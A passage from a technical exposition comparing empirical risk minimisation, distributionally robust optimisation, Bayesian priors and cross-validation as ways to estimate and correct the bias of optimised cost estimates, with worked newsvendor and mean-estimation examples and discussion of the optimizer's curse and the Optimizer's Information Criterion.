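| Standard Kullback–Leibler set | −0.04 | 0.05 |

Only the two DRO methods stayed within the limit, and the one using the standard set did so mostly by not investing. The test puts the standard set at a disadvantage, because it treats 36 records as 36 possible outcomes, and standard sets perform worst with so many outcomes and so little data.

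A wrong prior did less harm than one might expect in Gupta's simulations. With 300 records, a prior that strongly favoured a single wrong outcome needed a weight of about 175 records before the portfolios exceeded the risk limit more than 10% of the time.

### Sets aimed at the cost

Fang and colleagues define the set directly through the cost. It contains every distribution Q for which

E_Q[h(z, ξ)] ≤ vₙ(z) + ε for every possible decision z,

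subject to a limit on the average squared size of ξ. Two distributions that give every decision the same expected cost, like those of the shop with two products, count as identical. The radius ε needed to contain P0 shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, however many quantities each outcome has. It does depend on the number of quantities in the decision. Fang and colleagues also prove guarantees for some distributions with heavier tails than the traditional bound allows.

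The definition implies that the worst-case cost of any decision is at most its training cost plus ε. If the opponent can add the full ε to the cost of every decision, the method chooses the same decision as ERM. This happens in the original shop after demands of 10 and 30. With ε = 5 and a loose enough limit on the size of demand, the opponent can move them to 5 and 35, which adds 5 to the cost of every order from 10 to 30. The method can improve on ERM only where the limits on other decisions, or the limit on the size of ξ, restrict the added cost of some decisions more than others.

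Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this happens. They compared their method with ERM and with Wasserstein DRO using squared distances, on newsvendor problems where the aim was to reduce the average cost in the worst cases. With three products, the targeted set had the lowest average cost on new data for all four types of demand tested, most clearly when demand had heavy tails. With a single product, the three methods performed similarly. Fang and colleagues chose every radius using validation data, so the experiments support the shape of the set but do not test the formula for its radius.

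### Mixing the average and the worst case

Tsang and Shehadeh keep the ordinary ambiguity set and reduce its influence. Their objective is

(1 − θ) × training cost + θ × worst-case cost,

with θ between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 gives ERM, and setting it to 1 gives DRO. The BDR model is the special case in which the set is a ball around the empirical distribution.

The mixture helps most with moment sets. With unlimited records and θ = 0.5, it lowers the shop's cost estimate from 8.16 to 7.42. If θ shrinks to zero as n grows, the estimate converges to the true optimal cost of 6.67, which it can never do with a moment set alone.

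For a Wasserstein ball, the mixture may add nothing. When the worst case equals the training cost plus a multiple of the radius, a weight of θ is equivalent to multiplying the radius by θ. For example, a radius of 5 with θ = 0.4 has the same effect as a radius of 2. The two adjustments differ when a limit on outcomes stops the worst case from growing in proportion to the radius, but the user then has to choose two numbers.

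## Reading the cost estimate: which way each method errs

Whether a cost estimate tends to be too low or too high depends on the method that produced it. For every method except ERM, it also depends on facts about the true distribution that the user does not know.

### The sign of the bias

ERM's estimate is too low on average. It is the lowest training cost, so it never exceeds the training cost of x₀, the best decision under P0, which on average equals the true optimal cost, v(x₀). ERM's estimate is unbiased only if x₀ minimises the training cost in almost every sample.

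Whenever the ambiguity set contains P0, DRO's estimate is at least the true cost of the chosen decision. That cost is at least the true optimal cost, v(x₀), so the estimate is too.

The proof that DRO does not underestimate the cost requires the ball to contain the true distribution P0. A ball of radius zero contains only the empirical distribution, so DRO reduces to ERM and the estimate is too low. If the estimate rises smoothly with the radius, it is also too low over some range of small radii, and a radius chosen by cross-validation to give good decisions may well fall in that range. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the empirical distribution can never contain a continuous P0, so the proof does not apply in that case.

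*Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* describes DRO as biased upwards. Its proof includes the condition that the ball contains P0, but the theorem it cites guarantees this only with probability 1 − η. The estimate is therefore at least the true optimal cost in most samples. This does not settle the sign of the bias, because the bias is an average over all samples, including those where the ball misses P0. If costs cannot be negative, the average estimate is at least (1 − η) v(x₀), or 95% of the true optimal cost when η is 0.05, so any downward bias is small.

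### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a simpler form of ERM's problem, which arises when someone chooses from a short list of options. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their main example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. Higher values are better here, so an optimistic estimate is too high.

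Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The chosen option is worth zero, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

Equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler also considered options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made the published disappointments too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, supplied new figures:

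| Separation Δ | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The curse therefore fades much more slowly than readers of the original paper would have thought. At a separation of 1, the analyst finds the best option almost three-quarters of the time but still overestimates the value of the choice by 0.54 on average. The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them.

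Picking the option with the highest estimate can still be sensible. In the example with three equal options, no other rule would have done better. Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the naive estimate of what the choice is worth, not the choice itself. In his example, a decision tree, chance first determines which of many situations arises, and the decision-maker then picks between two options with uncertain payoffs. Suppose both options are worth zero in every situation and the estimates again have independent errors of standard deviation 1. The better-looking option then appears to be worth 0.56 on average, and so does the whole tree. Averaging over more situations does not help, because the estimate for the chosen option is biased upward in every situation.

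The better-known winner's curse has a similar structure. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. The winner's curse comes from competition between bidders, whereas the optimizer's curse affects a single person comparing options.

Correlation between the estimates weakens the curse. Suppose two options have equal true values and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. In ERM the errors are strongly correlated, because the same sample determines the training cost of every decision. This is why ERM can search over infinitely many decisions without its cost estimate becoming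 absurdly low.

### Estimating a mean

A small statistical problem allows an exact comparison of the methods. The decision is a number x, the cost is (x − ξ)², and ξ has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The expected cost is v(x) = 1 + (x − 1)², so the best decision is 1 and the true optimal cost is 1. The learner has ten independent draws of ξ. If x̄ is their mean and s² is their variance, calculated with a divisor of n, the training cost is

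vₙ(x) = s² + (x − x̄)².

**ERM** picks x̄ and returns s², which averages (n − 1)/n = 0.90. The true cost of x̄ averages 1 + 1/n = 1.10, so the estimate is on average 0.10 below the true optimal cost and 0.20 below the cost the learner will face. The training cost of the fixed decision x = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.45, so searching over all values of x lowers the estimate by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas choosing among three independent options produced a bias of 0.85 standard deviations.

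**Ridge regularisation** adds λx² to the training cost. It picks x̄/(1 + λ) and returns

s² + x̄² λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, this averages exactly 1.00, which is the true optimal cost. If the true mean were 0, the average would be 0.91, and if it were 3, the average would be 1.73, although the true optimal cost would still be 1. The penalty depends on how far the mean is from zero, which has nothing to do with how variable the outcomes are.

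The agreement at a true mean of 1 arises at least partly because, in this problem, the same strength, 1/(n × the squared true mean), makes the estimate unbiased and gives the best decisions. But calculating that strength requires knowing the true mean, which the learner has to estimate.

Which number the software reports also matters, because some programs leave out the penalty and give only the training cost of the penalised decision. With λ = 0.1 and a true mean of 1, that cost averages 0.91, almost as low as ERM's.

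If the penalty f is never negative, the minimum of the penalised objective is at least ERM's minimum and at most the objective's value at x₀. Its average therefore lies between the average of ERM's minimum and v(x₀) + λ f(x₀). If the penalty is zero at the best decision, x₀, the estimate cannot be too high on average. A user who has chosen the reference point perfectly should therefore expect an estimate that is too low, as happens when the true mean is 0.

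**A Dirichlet process prior** needs a guessed distribution G and a weight α. Let G have mean m and the correct variance of 1, and let α = 1, so that G has a share w = 1/11 of the total weight. The minimum of the objective is

w + (1 − w) s² + w(1 − w)(x̄ − m)².

This is the variance of a mixture of the guess and the data. It averages 0.92 if m is right and 1.25 if m is wrong by 2. A bad guess raises the estimate because the mixture then has two separate centres, which makes the outcomes look more spread out than they are.

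An error in the guessed variance changes the estimate without changing the decision. When the guessed mean is right, the estimate averages 1.19 with a guessed variance of 4 and 0.83 with a guessed variance of zero, which is below even ERM's average. The same thing happened in the shop, where the owner guessed that demand never varied.

As with the penalty, the minimum is at most the objective's value at x₀, so the average estimate is at most v(x₀) plus w times the amount by which the cost of x₀ under the guess G exceeds its true cost. If G is exactly P0, this excess is zero, but the average estimate is still too low because the rest of the weight is on the sample.

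**Wasserstein DRO** is easiest to calculate here with a ball of order 2, whose radius ε limits the root mean square distance that probability can move. The worst-case cost of x is then (√vₙ(x) + ε)². This is smallest at x̄ for every ε, so DRO makes the same decision as ERM and estimates the cost as (s + ε)². The estimate averages 0.99 for ε = 0.05, 1.09 for ε = 0.1 and 1.54 for ε = 0.3.

No distribution that gives ten points equal weight is within 0.20 of the normal distribution P0, because each point has to represent a tenth of the probability. Balls of radius 0.05 and 0.1 therefore never contain P0. The smaller ball gives an estimate slightly below the true optimal cost, but the larger one gives an estimate above it, which shows that containing P0, though sufficient for an overestimate, is not necessary. The root mean square distance between the sample and P0 is 0.51, and at a radius of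 0.5 the estimate averages 2.07, more than twice the true optimal cost.

The averages for all four methods are as follows. The true mean is 1 unless stated, and the true optimal cost is always 1.

| Method | Average cost estimate | Average true cost of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1, true mean 0 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1, true mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1, true mean 3 | 1.73 | 1.16 |
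| Dirichlet prior, guessed mean right | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Dirichlet prior, guessed mean wrong by 2 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| DRO, radius 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| DRO, radius 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.10 |

The methods differ far more in their cost estimates than in the quality of their decisions. Only ERM has a bias whose sign is known in advance. DRO's estimate is too high if its ambiguity set contains P0 and may be too low otherwise. With a penalty or a prior, the sign depends on how the penalty's reference point or the prior's guess compares with the truth.

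Even the direction of ERM's bias is fixed only relative to P0. If the variance of ξ fell to 0.25 in deployment, ERM's estimate of 0.90 would be much too high. The DRO proof also holds for a target distribution if the ambiguity set contains it. Suppose the mean shifts from 1 to 3, and the learner has unlimited old data and a ball of radius 2, which is just large enough. The DRO estimate is then (1 + 2)² = 9. The actual cost of the decision is 5, so the estimate is safe but too high by 4.

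### When the prior is right

A Bayesian estimate has an attractive property that none of the averages in the table reveals. For any data D, it is the posterior average of the cost of the chosen decision:

estimate = E[v(x̂) | D].

The decision x̂ depends only on D, so choosing it after seeing D does not disturb this equality. Averaging over all possible data gives

average estimate = average of v(x̂).

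The estimate is therefore right on average for the decision the user makes. As an estimate of the true optimal cost, it is on average too high, or at best right, because v(x̂) is never below the true optimal cost. Here "on average" means over both samples and true distributions drawn from the prior. For a particular true distribution, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Smith and Winkler used this property to remove the optimizer's curse. Their procedure, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to assign a prior to the true values, update it with the value estimates, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Suppose the three true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the analyst's errors have variance 1 as before. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20, while the chosen option is worth 0.60 on average.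 The posterior mean is half the raw estimate, so it also averages 0.60, and the expected disappointment is zero. The best of the three options is worth 0.85 on average, so the corrected figure underestimates what the analyst could have achieved with perfect information.

Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, but shrinkage can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.2.

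Suppose the learner in the mean-estimation problem knows the variance is 1 and gives the mean a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean is x̄/1.1, the same decision as ridge regularisation with λ = 0.1. The Bayesian cost estimate is the noise variance plus the posterior variance of the mean, 1 + 1/11 = 1.09, for every sample. The ridge estimate averaged 0.91, 1.00 or 1.73, depending on the true mean. The true cost of the shared decision averaged 1.08, 1.09 or 1.16 in the same three cases, so the Bayesian estimate was much closer in each. A posterior mode and a posterior average can therefore give the same decision but very different cost estimates.

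This result depends heavily on the prior being accurate. If the true mean is 3, which is very unlikely under the prior, the Bayesian estimate is 0.07 too low. A wrong likelihood is far more damaging. If the variance is really 4 and the true mean is 1, the estimate is still 1.09, but the decision costs 4.34 on average. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy on practical grounds, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

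A Dirichlet process prior can be wrong even when its guess for the distribution is right. In the table, a perfect guess led to an estimate of 0.92 for a decision that cost 1.08. With α = 1, distributions drawn from the prior tend to be quite different from the guess. Their variance averages 0.5, and their means typically differ from the guessed mean by 0.71. If the true distribution were drawn from this prior, the Bayesian estimate and the cost of the decision would both average 0.55, and the true optimal cost would average 0.50. A normal distribution identical to the guess would be a very unusual draw. A user who sets a low α because they are unsure of the guess therefore can't expect a calibrated cost estimate if the guess turns out to be good.

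Internet companies run thousands of randomised experiments and launch the product changes that appear to work. This selection makes the effects of launched changes look too large. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no correction for this, because the posterior already accounts for the data used to make the selection. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Dawid's argument holds if each experiment tests a different change and the true effects are draws from the prior.

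The argument fails if the company tests one change repeatedly and analyses only the successful experiments. Suppose the change has no effect, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the company keeps only those above 1. The estimates it keeps average 1.53. Combining ten of them with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 gives a posterior mean of about 1.39. Adding more successful experiments would increase confidence in the wrong answer. Someone who fits a model to several samples and reports only the lowest cost estimate makes the same mistake, and using the right prior will not correct it.

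To reduce the harm from a wrong prior, Mudd and colleagues estimate the prior's variance from past experiments, then widen it for experiments with unusually large effects. With an estimated prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, a standard Bayesian update would shrink an observed effect of 10 to 5. Their method shrinks it only to 9.6, but shrinks an effect of 1 to 0.33. This avoids shrinking real breakthroughs too much. But the prior now depends on the same observation that updates it, so the exact calibration argument no longer applies.

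### Estimates that are seldom too low

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. In the mean-estimation problem, the estimate from DRO with a radius of 0.05 almost matches the true optimal cost on average, but the true cost of its decision exceeds the estimate in 64% of samples. This happens in 71% of samples for ERM and 22% for DRO with a radius of 0.3. Someone setting a budget may care more about these percentages than about the average error.

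Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021), in *From Data to Decisions*, call this probability the out-of-sample disappointment. (Smith and Winkler use "disappointment" for an amount, not a probability.) They point out that a sample average disappoints about half the time even for a fixed decision. A larger sample makes the average more accurate, but the average is still about as likely to fall below the true cost as above it. An estimate that seldom disappoints must therefore include a margin.

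They then ask for the smallest margin that does the job. The requirement is that, whatever the true distribution, the probability of disappointment must fall at least about as fast as e^(−rn), where the user chooses the rate r. They allow any estimate that is a continuous function of the decision and the empirical distribution, so nothing in the set-up favours DRO. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, one estimate turns out to be the lowest for every decision and every possible sample, and it is a worst-case cost. The ambiguity set contains every distribution P for which

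Σᵢ p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ / Pᵢ) ≤ r,

where p̂ᵢ is the share of the sample with outcome i.

This is a Kullback–Leibler ball with the two distributions in the opposite order from usual, which lets P put some probability on outcomes that have not yet occurred. Suppose the shop's owner has seen a demand of 30 on both days and knows that demand can only be 10, 20 or 30. The condition becomes P(30) ≥ e^(−r). With r = 0.1, the worst case puts a probability of 0.095 on a demand of 10. An order of 30 would cost 20 at that demand, so its estimated cost is 1.90. The usual ball would leave the estimate at zero.

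If the ball contains P0, the worst-case cost is at least the true cost, so disappointment can occur only if the sample is further than r from P0. By Sanov's theorem, the chance of such a sample falls at about the rate e^(−rn). This argument holds for any decision, including one chosen from the same data.

Suppose that a rival method gives a lower estimate for some decision and some sample. Then under some distribution strictly inside the ball around that sample, the decision costs more than the rival estimate. If that distribution is the true one, samples close to this one occur with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rn), and all of them lead to disappointment. The rival method therefore violates the requirement.

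Van Parys and colleagues also show that, for finite samples with d possible outcomes, the probability of disappointment is at most (n + 1)^d × e^(−rn). For the shop with r = 0.1, this bound is useless after 100 days because it is greater than 1, and it first falls below 5% after 188 days. The optimality result concerns only how fast the probability of disappointment declines in large samples, so it does not show that the method is best for an owner with ten days of records.

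The guarantee also prevents the estimate from converging to the true cost, because r stays fixed as data accumulate, whereas most radii for sampling error shrink. With unlimited records and r = 0.1, the owner would order 20 and estimate the cost at 8.47, although the true cost is 6.67. A smaller r reduces this gap but makes the probability of disappointment fall more slowly.

The estimate also depends on the worst outcome the user considers possible. If demand could fall to zero, the estimate after two recorded days of 30 would rise from 1.90 to 2.85. Van Parys and colleagues extend their analysis to continuous outcomes, but only within a bounded region. With squared cost and normally distributed outcomes, an opponent can put a tiny probability on an arbitrarily distant value, so the estimate is infinite for every positive r.

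## Correcting the bias

A user can correct a biased cost estimate either by changing the objective so that its minimum is right on average, or by keeping the decision and correcting its estimated cost afterwards.

The two approaches usually estimate different quantities. In the mean-estimation problem with ten draws, ERM's estimated cost averages 0.90, while the true optimal cost is 1.00 and the true cost of ERM's decision averages 1.10. A correction that gives the right average for one of these true costs is therefore off by 0.10 for the other. Companies that launch whichever product change did best in a trial have a similar problem. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three definitions of the winner's curse in randomised experiments and suggests that no single correction is likely to be best for all of them.

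### Mixing the average and the worst case

The Bayesian distributionally robust (BDR) model from *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* changes the objective. It minimises

β × (worst-case cost of x) + (1 − β) × vₙ(x),

where the worst case is over a ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution and β is between 0 and 1. (Shapiro and colleagues' Bayesian-DRO, which averages worst cases over a posterior, is a different model. Dellaporta, O’Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, use Bayesian DRO as a benchmark for their own method.)

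As in Tsang and Shehadeh's mixture, a weight of 0 gives ERM and a weight of 1 gives DRO. For any β below 1, dividing the objective by 1 − β turns it into

vₙ(x) + β/(1 − β) × (worst-case cost of x),

which is regularised ERM with the worst-case cost as the penalty.

The connection with Bayesian methods is looser. The derivation starts from the Dirichlet process objective. Because the guessed distribution G is hard to choose, the next step replaces G with the worst distribution in a ball around it. A ball of radius zero gives back the original prior. But the user still has to supply G, so the last step moves the centre of the ball to the empirical distribution, which the paper justifies only "non-rigorously". The final model contains no guess about the data, so calling it Bayesian slightly overstates the connection.

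To solve the problem with a Wasserstein ball, we can rewrite the worst-case cost of x as

the minimum, over γ ≥ 0, of: γε + (1/n) Σᵢ max over ξ of [h(x, ξ) − γ × distance(ξ, ξᵢ)].

In the formula, an opponent moves each observation to the point that maximises the cost minus a penalty of γ per unit of distance moved. In the shop, the cost rises by at most 1 per unit of demand, so at γ = 1 no move raises the cost by more than the penalty, and the formula gives the training cost plus ε, as before. The BDR objective adds the ordinary training cost with its own weight, and the user minimises over x and γ together. For a support vector machine, this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely.

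### Why some weight is unbiased

The main theorem about bias is that, for every sample size, some β makes the BDR estimate equal the true optimal cost on average. This follows because the average estimate at β = 0 is ERM's, which is at or below the true optimal cost, and at β = 1 it is DRO's, which is at or above the true optimal cost if the ball contains P0. The worst-case cost is never below the training cost, so raising β never lowers the estimate, and the estimate changes continuously with β. The average must therefore equal the true optimal cost for some β from 0 to 1.

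In the mean-estimation problem, with the ball of order 2 used earlier, every β leads to the decision x̄ and the estimate

s² + β(2εs + ε²).

ERM's shortfall is 0.10. At a radius of 0.1, the bracket averages 0.195, so the unbiased β is about 0.51. At a radius of 0.3, it averages 0.644, so the unbiased β is about 0.16. At a radius of 0.05, no β removes the bias, because even β = 1 raises the average estimate only to 0.99.

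The ball of radius 0.1 has an unbiased β even though it never contains P0, so the proof's condition is stricter than necessary. An unbiased β requires only that DRO's average estimate be at least the true optimal cost, which a user cannot check without knowing that cost.

The right β also depends on the unknown distribution. At a radius of 0.3, the right β is 0.07 if the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.33 if they have a standard deviation of 2. Using 0.16 in the second case would give an average estimate of 3.79, when the true optimal cost is 4.00. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show how to find β, and suggests tuning it, for example with the bootstrap.

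A bootstrap for this purpose would treat the ten recorded outcomes as the whole population. The lowest possible cost in that population is s², which the user knows. The user could then draw new samples of ten from it, compute the BDR estimate for each, and adjust β until the estimates average s². But the same samples also show that ERM's estimate falls short by s²/n on average. Adding s²/n to ERM's estimate gives an average of 0.99 without using β or a ball.

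DRO can also be unbiased without β. If its estimate rises smoothly from ERM's as the radius grows, some radius must make the estimate correct on average. In the mean-estimation problem, this radius is about 0.053. BDR gives the user a second way to adjust the estimate, but its ability to be unbiased is not an advantage over DRO.

### Limits of an unbiased weight

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor basis for a budget. With a radius of 0.3 and β = 0.16, the true cost of the decision exceeds the estimate in 63% of samples. Raising β to 1 reduces this to 22%. A user who wants an estimate that is seldom too low therefore needs a larger β than one who wants it to be right on average. The β needed also depends on the target. Matching the average cost of the chosen decision, 1.10, requires β = 0.31 at a radius of 0.3, and no β is large enough at a radius of 0.1.

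Removing the bias does not improve the decision either. Here every β leads to x̄, so the learner's true cost is the same as under ERM. In problems where β does change the decision, the value that makes the estimate unbiased need not be the one that minimises the true cost.

*Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* makes the stronger claim that BDR's estimation bias is smaller than ERM's by a factor of 1 − β for every decision x. The inequality behind this claim assumes that the ball contains P0, and it limits only how far BDR can underestimate the cost. For a decision fixed in advance, the training cost is already unbiased, so adding part of a worst-case cost makes the estimate too high. In the mean-estimation problem, the fixed decision x = 1 has a true cost of 1.00 and an average training cost of 1.00, but its BDR cost with the same radius and β averages about 1.1. ERM's bias arises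 from choosing the decision that looks best on the sample, and BDR offsets it by raising the estimated cost of every decision.

With large samples, correcting for sampling error conflicts with protecting against shift. The paper proves that the BDR estimate converges to the true optimal cost, with the same limiting distribution as ERM's, if β shrinks faster than 1/√n and some technical conditions hold. But a β that shrinks this fast soon removes any protection against a lasting shift. In the earlier example of a mean that moves from 1 to 3, DRO estimated a cost of 9 for a decision that cost 5, and ERM would have estimated 1. A β of 0.5 would give the correct estimate after the shift, but β would have to be zero for the estimate to be unbiased under the old distribution.

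### The BDR experiments

*Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* tests BDR on pairs of similar handwritten digits from MNIST: 1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. Each pair had between 13,782 and 15,170 images. In each of 100 trials, the experimenters trained support vector machines on a random four fifths of the images and measured their accuracy on the rest. The Wasserstein distance between two images was the largest difference in any single pixel, plus κ if their labels differed. The experimenters tried β at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, radii from 0.0001 to 0.09, and four values of κ.

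For both BDR and DRO, accuracy rose with the radius and then fell, peaking at radii between 0.005 and 0.05. In the main comparison, at a radius of 0.05 and κ = 0.25, ERM had the lowest average accuracy and the most variable results. BDR did best on all three pairs, and results were similar for the three values of β.

This comparison may make BDR look better than it is. A radius of 0.05 is at the top of the good range, where DRO is most likely to be too cautious. If labels could not change, β = 0.3 at this radius would be equivalent to DRO with a radius of 0.015, well inside the range. Because labels can change, the equivalence is only approximate, but a smaller radius might still have given DRO much of the same benefit. The experimenters also picked κ using accuracy on the test images, an advantage ERM could not share because it has no such setting.

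These results suggest that BDR can lead to better classifiers than ERM, but they are not evidence about the theorem on bias, because they measure accuracy rather than the gap between estimated and true cost. Testing the theorem would require recording the minimum of the objective for each of many samples and comparing the average with the true optimal cost. The test images came from the same source as the training images, with no deliberate shift, so the results concern sampling error.

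### Testing a decision on data it has not seen

The second approach leaves the objective alone and estimates the cost of the chosen decision. The simplest way is to test the decision on records not used to choose it. In the mean-estimation problem, the learner could choose x using five of the ten draws and average its cost over the other five. The resulting estimate is unbiased for that decision, but the decision is worse, with an average cost of 1.20 instead of 1.10. The estimate is also noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.80 compared with 0.42 for ERM's own estimate.

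Sometimes the costs in the records must also be estimated. A hospital's records, for example, show how patients responded to the treatment they received but not to the alternatives, so a model must predict the missing outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that the most effective way to split the data then requires four separate samples: one to train a model for choosing the policy, one to choose the policy, one to train a second model, and one to evaluate the policy with that second model. Splitting is sufficient only if the models' predictions are unbiased, and heavy regularisation can bias them.

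K-fold cross-validation wastes less data because each record takes a turn in the held-out part. We have already used it to choose a penalty strength. As a cost estimate, it has a small bias in the opposite direction to ERM's. The user will deploy a decision based on all n records, but each decision in the cross-validation is based on only (K − 1)n/K of them, so it tends to be slightly worse. Iyengar and colleagues calculate the resulting overestimate as approximately

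B / ((K − 1)n),

where B/n is roughly the amount by which sampling error raises the true cost of the decision. In the mean-estimation problem B is 1, so the overestimate is 0.10 for two folds and 0.025 for five. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single record at a time, reduces it to 0.011. But it requires solving the optimisation problem n times, which can be slow.

| Estimate | Extra problems to solve | Average |
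|---|---|---|
| ERM's training cost | 0 | 0.90 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 2 | 1.20 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 1.125 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 1.11 |
| Optimizer's Information Criterion | 0 | 1.08 |

The average true cost of the decision is 1.10. (The last row is the subject of the next part.)

Cross-validation evaluates a way of making decisions rather than one particular decision. If an unlucky sample gives x̄ = 1.6, the resulting decision costs 1.36, but cross-validation still estimates something close to the average of 1.10. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) makes this distinction for programmes that select a fixed number of recipients by estimated benefit. Re-learning the selection rule in each fold gives a fair estimate of the value of the learning procedure, but not of the rule already chosen. Keeping the chosen rule and refitting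 only the supporting prediction model does not solve the problem, because the rule has already favoured recipients whose scores were too high by chance.

Held-out records cannot reveal a shift here either. If the mean moves from 1 to 3 after the learner collects the data, the decision will cost 5.10 on average, and every estimate in the table will be far too low.

### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

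Iyengar and colleagues propose correcting the bias with the Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC), which does not require solving the problem again. It estimates how much each record has influenced the evaluation of its own cost.

Suppose we remove record i and choose again. The decision moves slightly away from what suited that record, so the record's cost usually rises. ERM's estimate misses this rise because every record has helped to choose the decision on which it is later tested. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures the rise by solving the problem again. OIC approximates it with derivatives and adds the following correction to the training cost:

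−(1/n) × the average over i of ∇h(x̂, ξᵢ) · IF(ξᵢ).

The gradient ∇h is the rate at which the record's cost changes with the decision. The influence function IF(ξᵢ) is approximately n times the change the record makes to the decision.

For the mean-estimation problem, each record moves x̄ towards itself by about (ξᵢ − x̄)/n, so its influence is ξᵢ − x̄. The gradient of its cost is 2(x̄ − ξᵢ). The product of influence and gradient is −2(ξᵢ − x̄)², which averages −2s² over the records, so the correction is 2s²/n. With ten records, the correction averages 0.18 and raises ERM's estimate from 0.90 to 1.08. The remaining error of 0.02 arises because s² underestimates the variance. In general, the error left after the correction shrinks faster than 1/n.

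When ERM chooses several numbers without constraints, the correction becomes

(1/n) × Tr[I⁻¹J],

where I is the matrix of average second derivatives of the cost, J is the average product of the gradient with itself, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the cost is a negative log-likelihood and the assumed model is correct, I equals J and the correction is the number of parameters divided by n. This is the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to compare models. OIC extends the idea to other costs and to constrained decisions. Constraints reduce the correction because they leave the decision less freedom to fit the sample.

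The bias also depends on how the user reaches the decision. Someone who first fits a probability model and then optimises against it does not choose the parameters to minimise the training cost, so a record can strongly influence the parameters without reducing its own cost much. In tests by Iyengar and colleagues with 10 assets and 50 observations, the training cost was 0.091 too low for ERM portfolios but only 0.030 too low for portfolios based on a fitted normal model, even though that model was wrong.

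### Using the correction with penalties, priors and worst cases

OIC starts from the decision's training cost, whichever method chose the decision, and leaves out DRO's worst-case estimate and the regularisation penalty. In the mean-estimation problem, DRO with a radius of 0.3 chooses x̄ and estimates a cost of 1.54, but OIC gives 1.08, the same as for ERM. With a ridge penalty of strength 0.1, the correction is 2s²/(1.1n), because the penalty weakens each record's influence on the decision. The corrected estimate then averages 1.07, compared with an average true cost of 1.09.

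The correction can also reveal a wrong model. In the earlier example, a Bayesian who believed the variance was 1 when it was 4 would estimate a cost of 1.09 for a decision that cost 4.34. OIC's estimate for the same decision averages 4.27. That estimate comes from the recorded costs, not the assumed likelihood, so the large gap between the two estimates suggests that the likelihood is wrong. Iyengar and colleagues develop this comparison into a formal measure of how much of a decision's estimated cost is due to a wrong model.

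Their portfolio experiments show why a corrected estimate helps in choosing a radius. They used phi-divergence DRO with a radius of ρ/n to choose portfolios of 40 assets from 100 observations. The true cost was lowest at ρ = 1, but the uncorrected training cost is always lowest at ρ = 0, which is ERM. Five-fold cross-validation overestimated the cost, while OIC followed it closely and was also lowest at ρ = 1. Leave-one-out cross-validation performed similarly to OIC but took much longer. The theory behind OIC covers this kind of DRO only when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it does not cover a radius set to protect against a lasting shift.

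Another experiment, with five assets and 100 observations, used each estimate to choose a limit on the portfolio weights. OIC found the best limit in 65% of 200 trials, ten-fold cross-validation in 63% and the uncorrected training cost in 6%. Cross-validation needed about ten times as much computation as OIC.

The size of the bias also matched the formula's prediction: doubling the sample from 50 to 100 about halved the gap for ten-asset ERM portfolios, from 0.091 to 0.045. With 100 observations, the average correction was 0.047 for OIC and 0.055 for five-fold cross-validation. OIC was less accurate in some other tests. In one set of problems with 20 assets and a fitted normal model, the true gap was 0.29, while the estimate was 0.50 from OIC and 0.32 from five-fold cross-validation.

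### Where the correction breaks down

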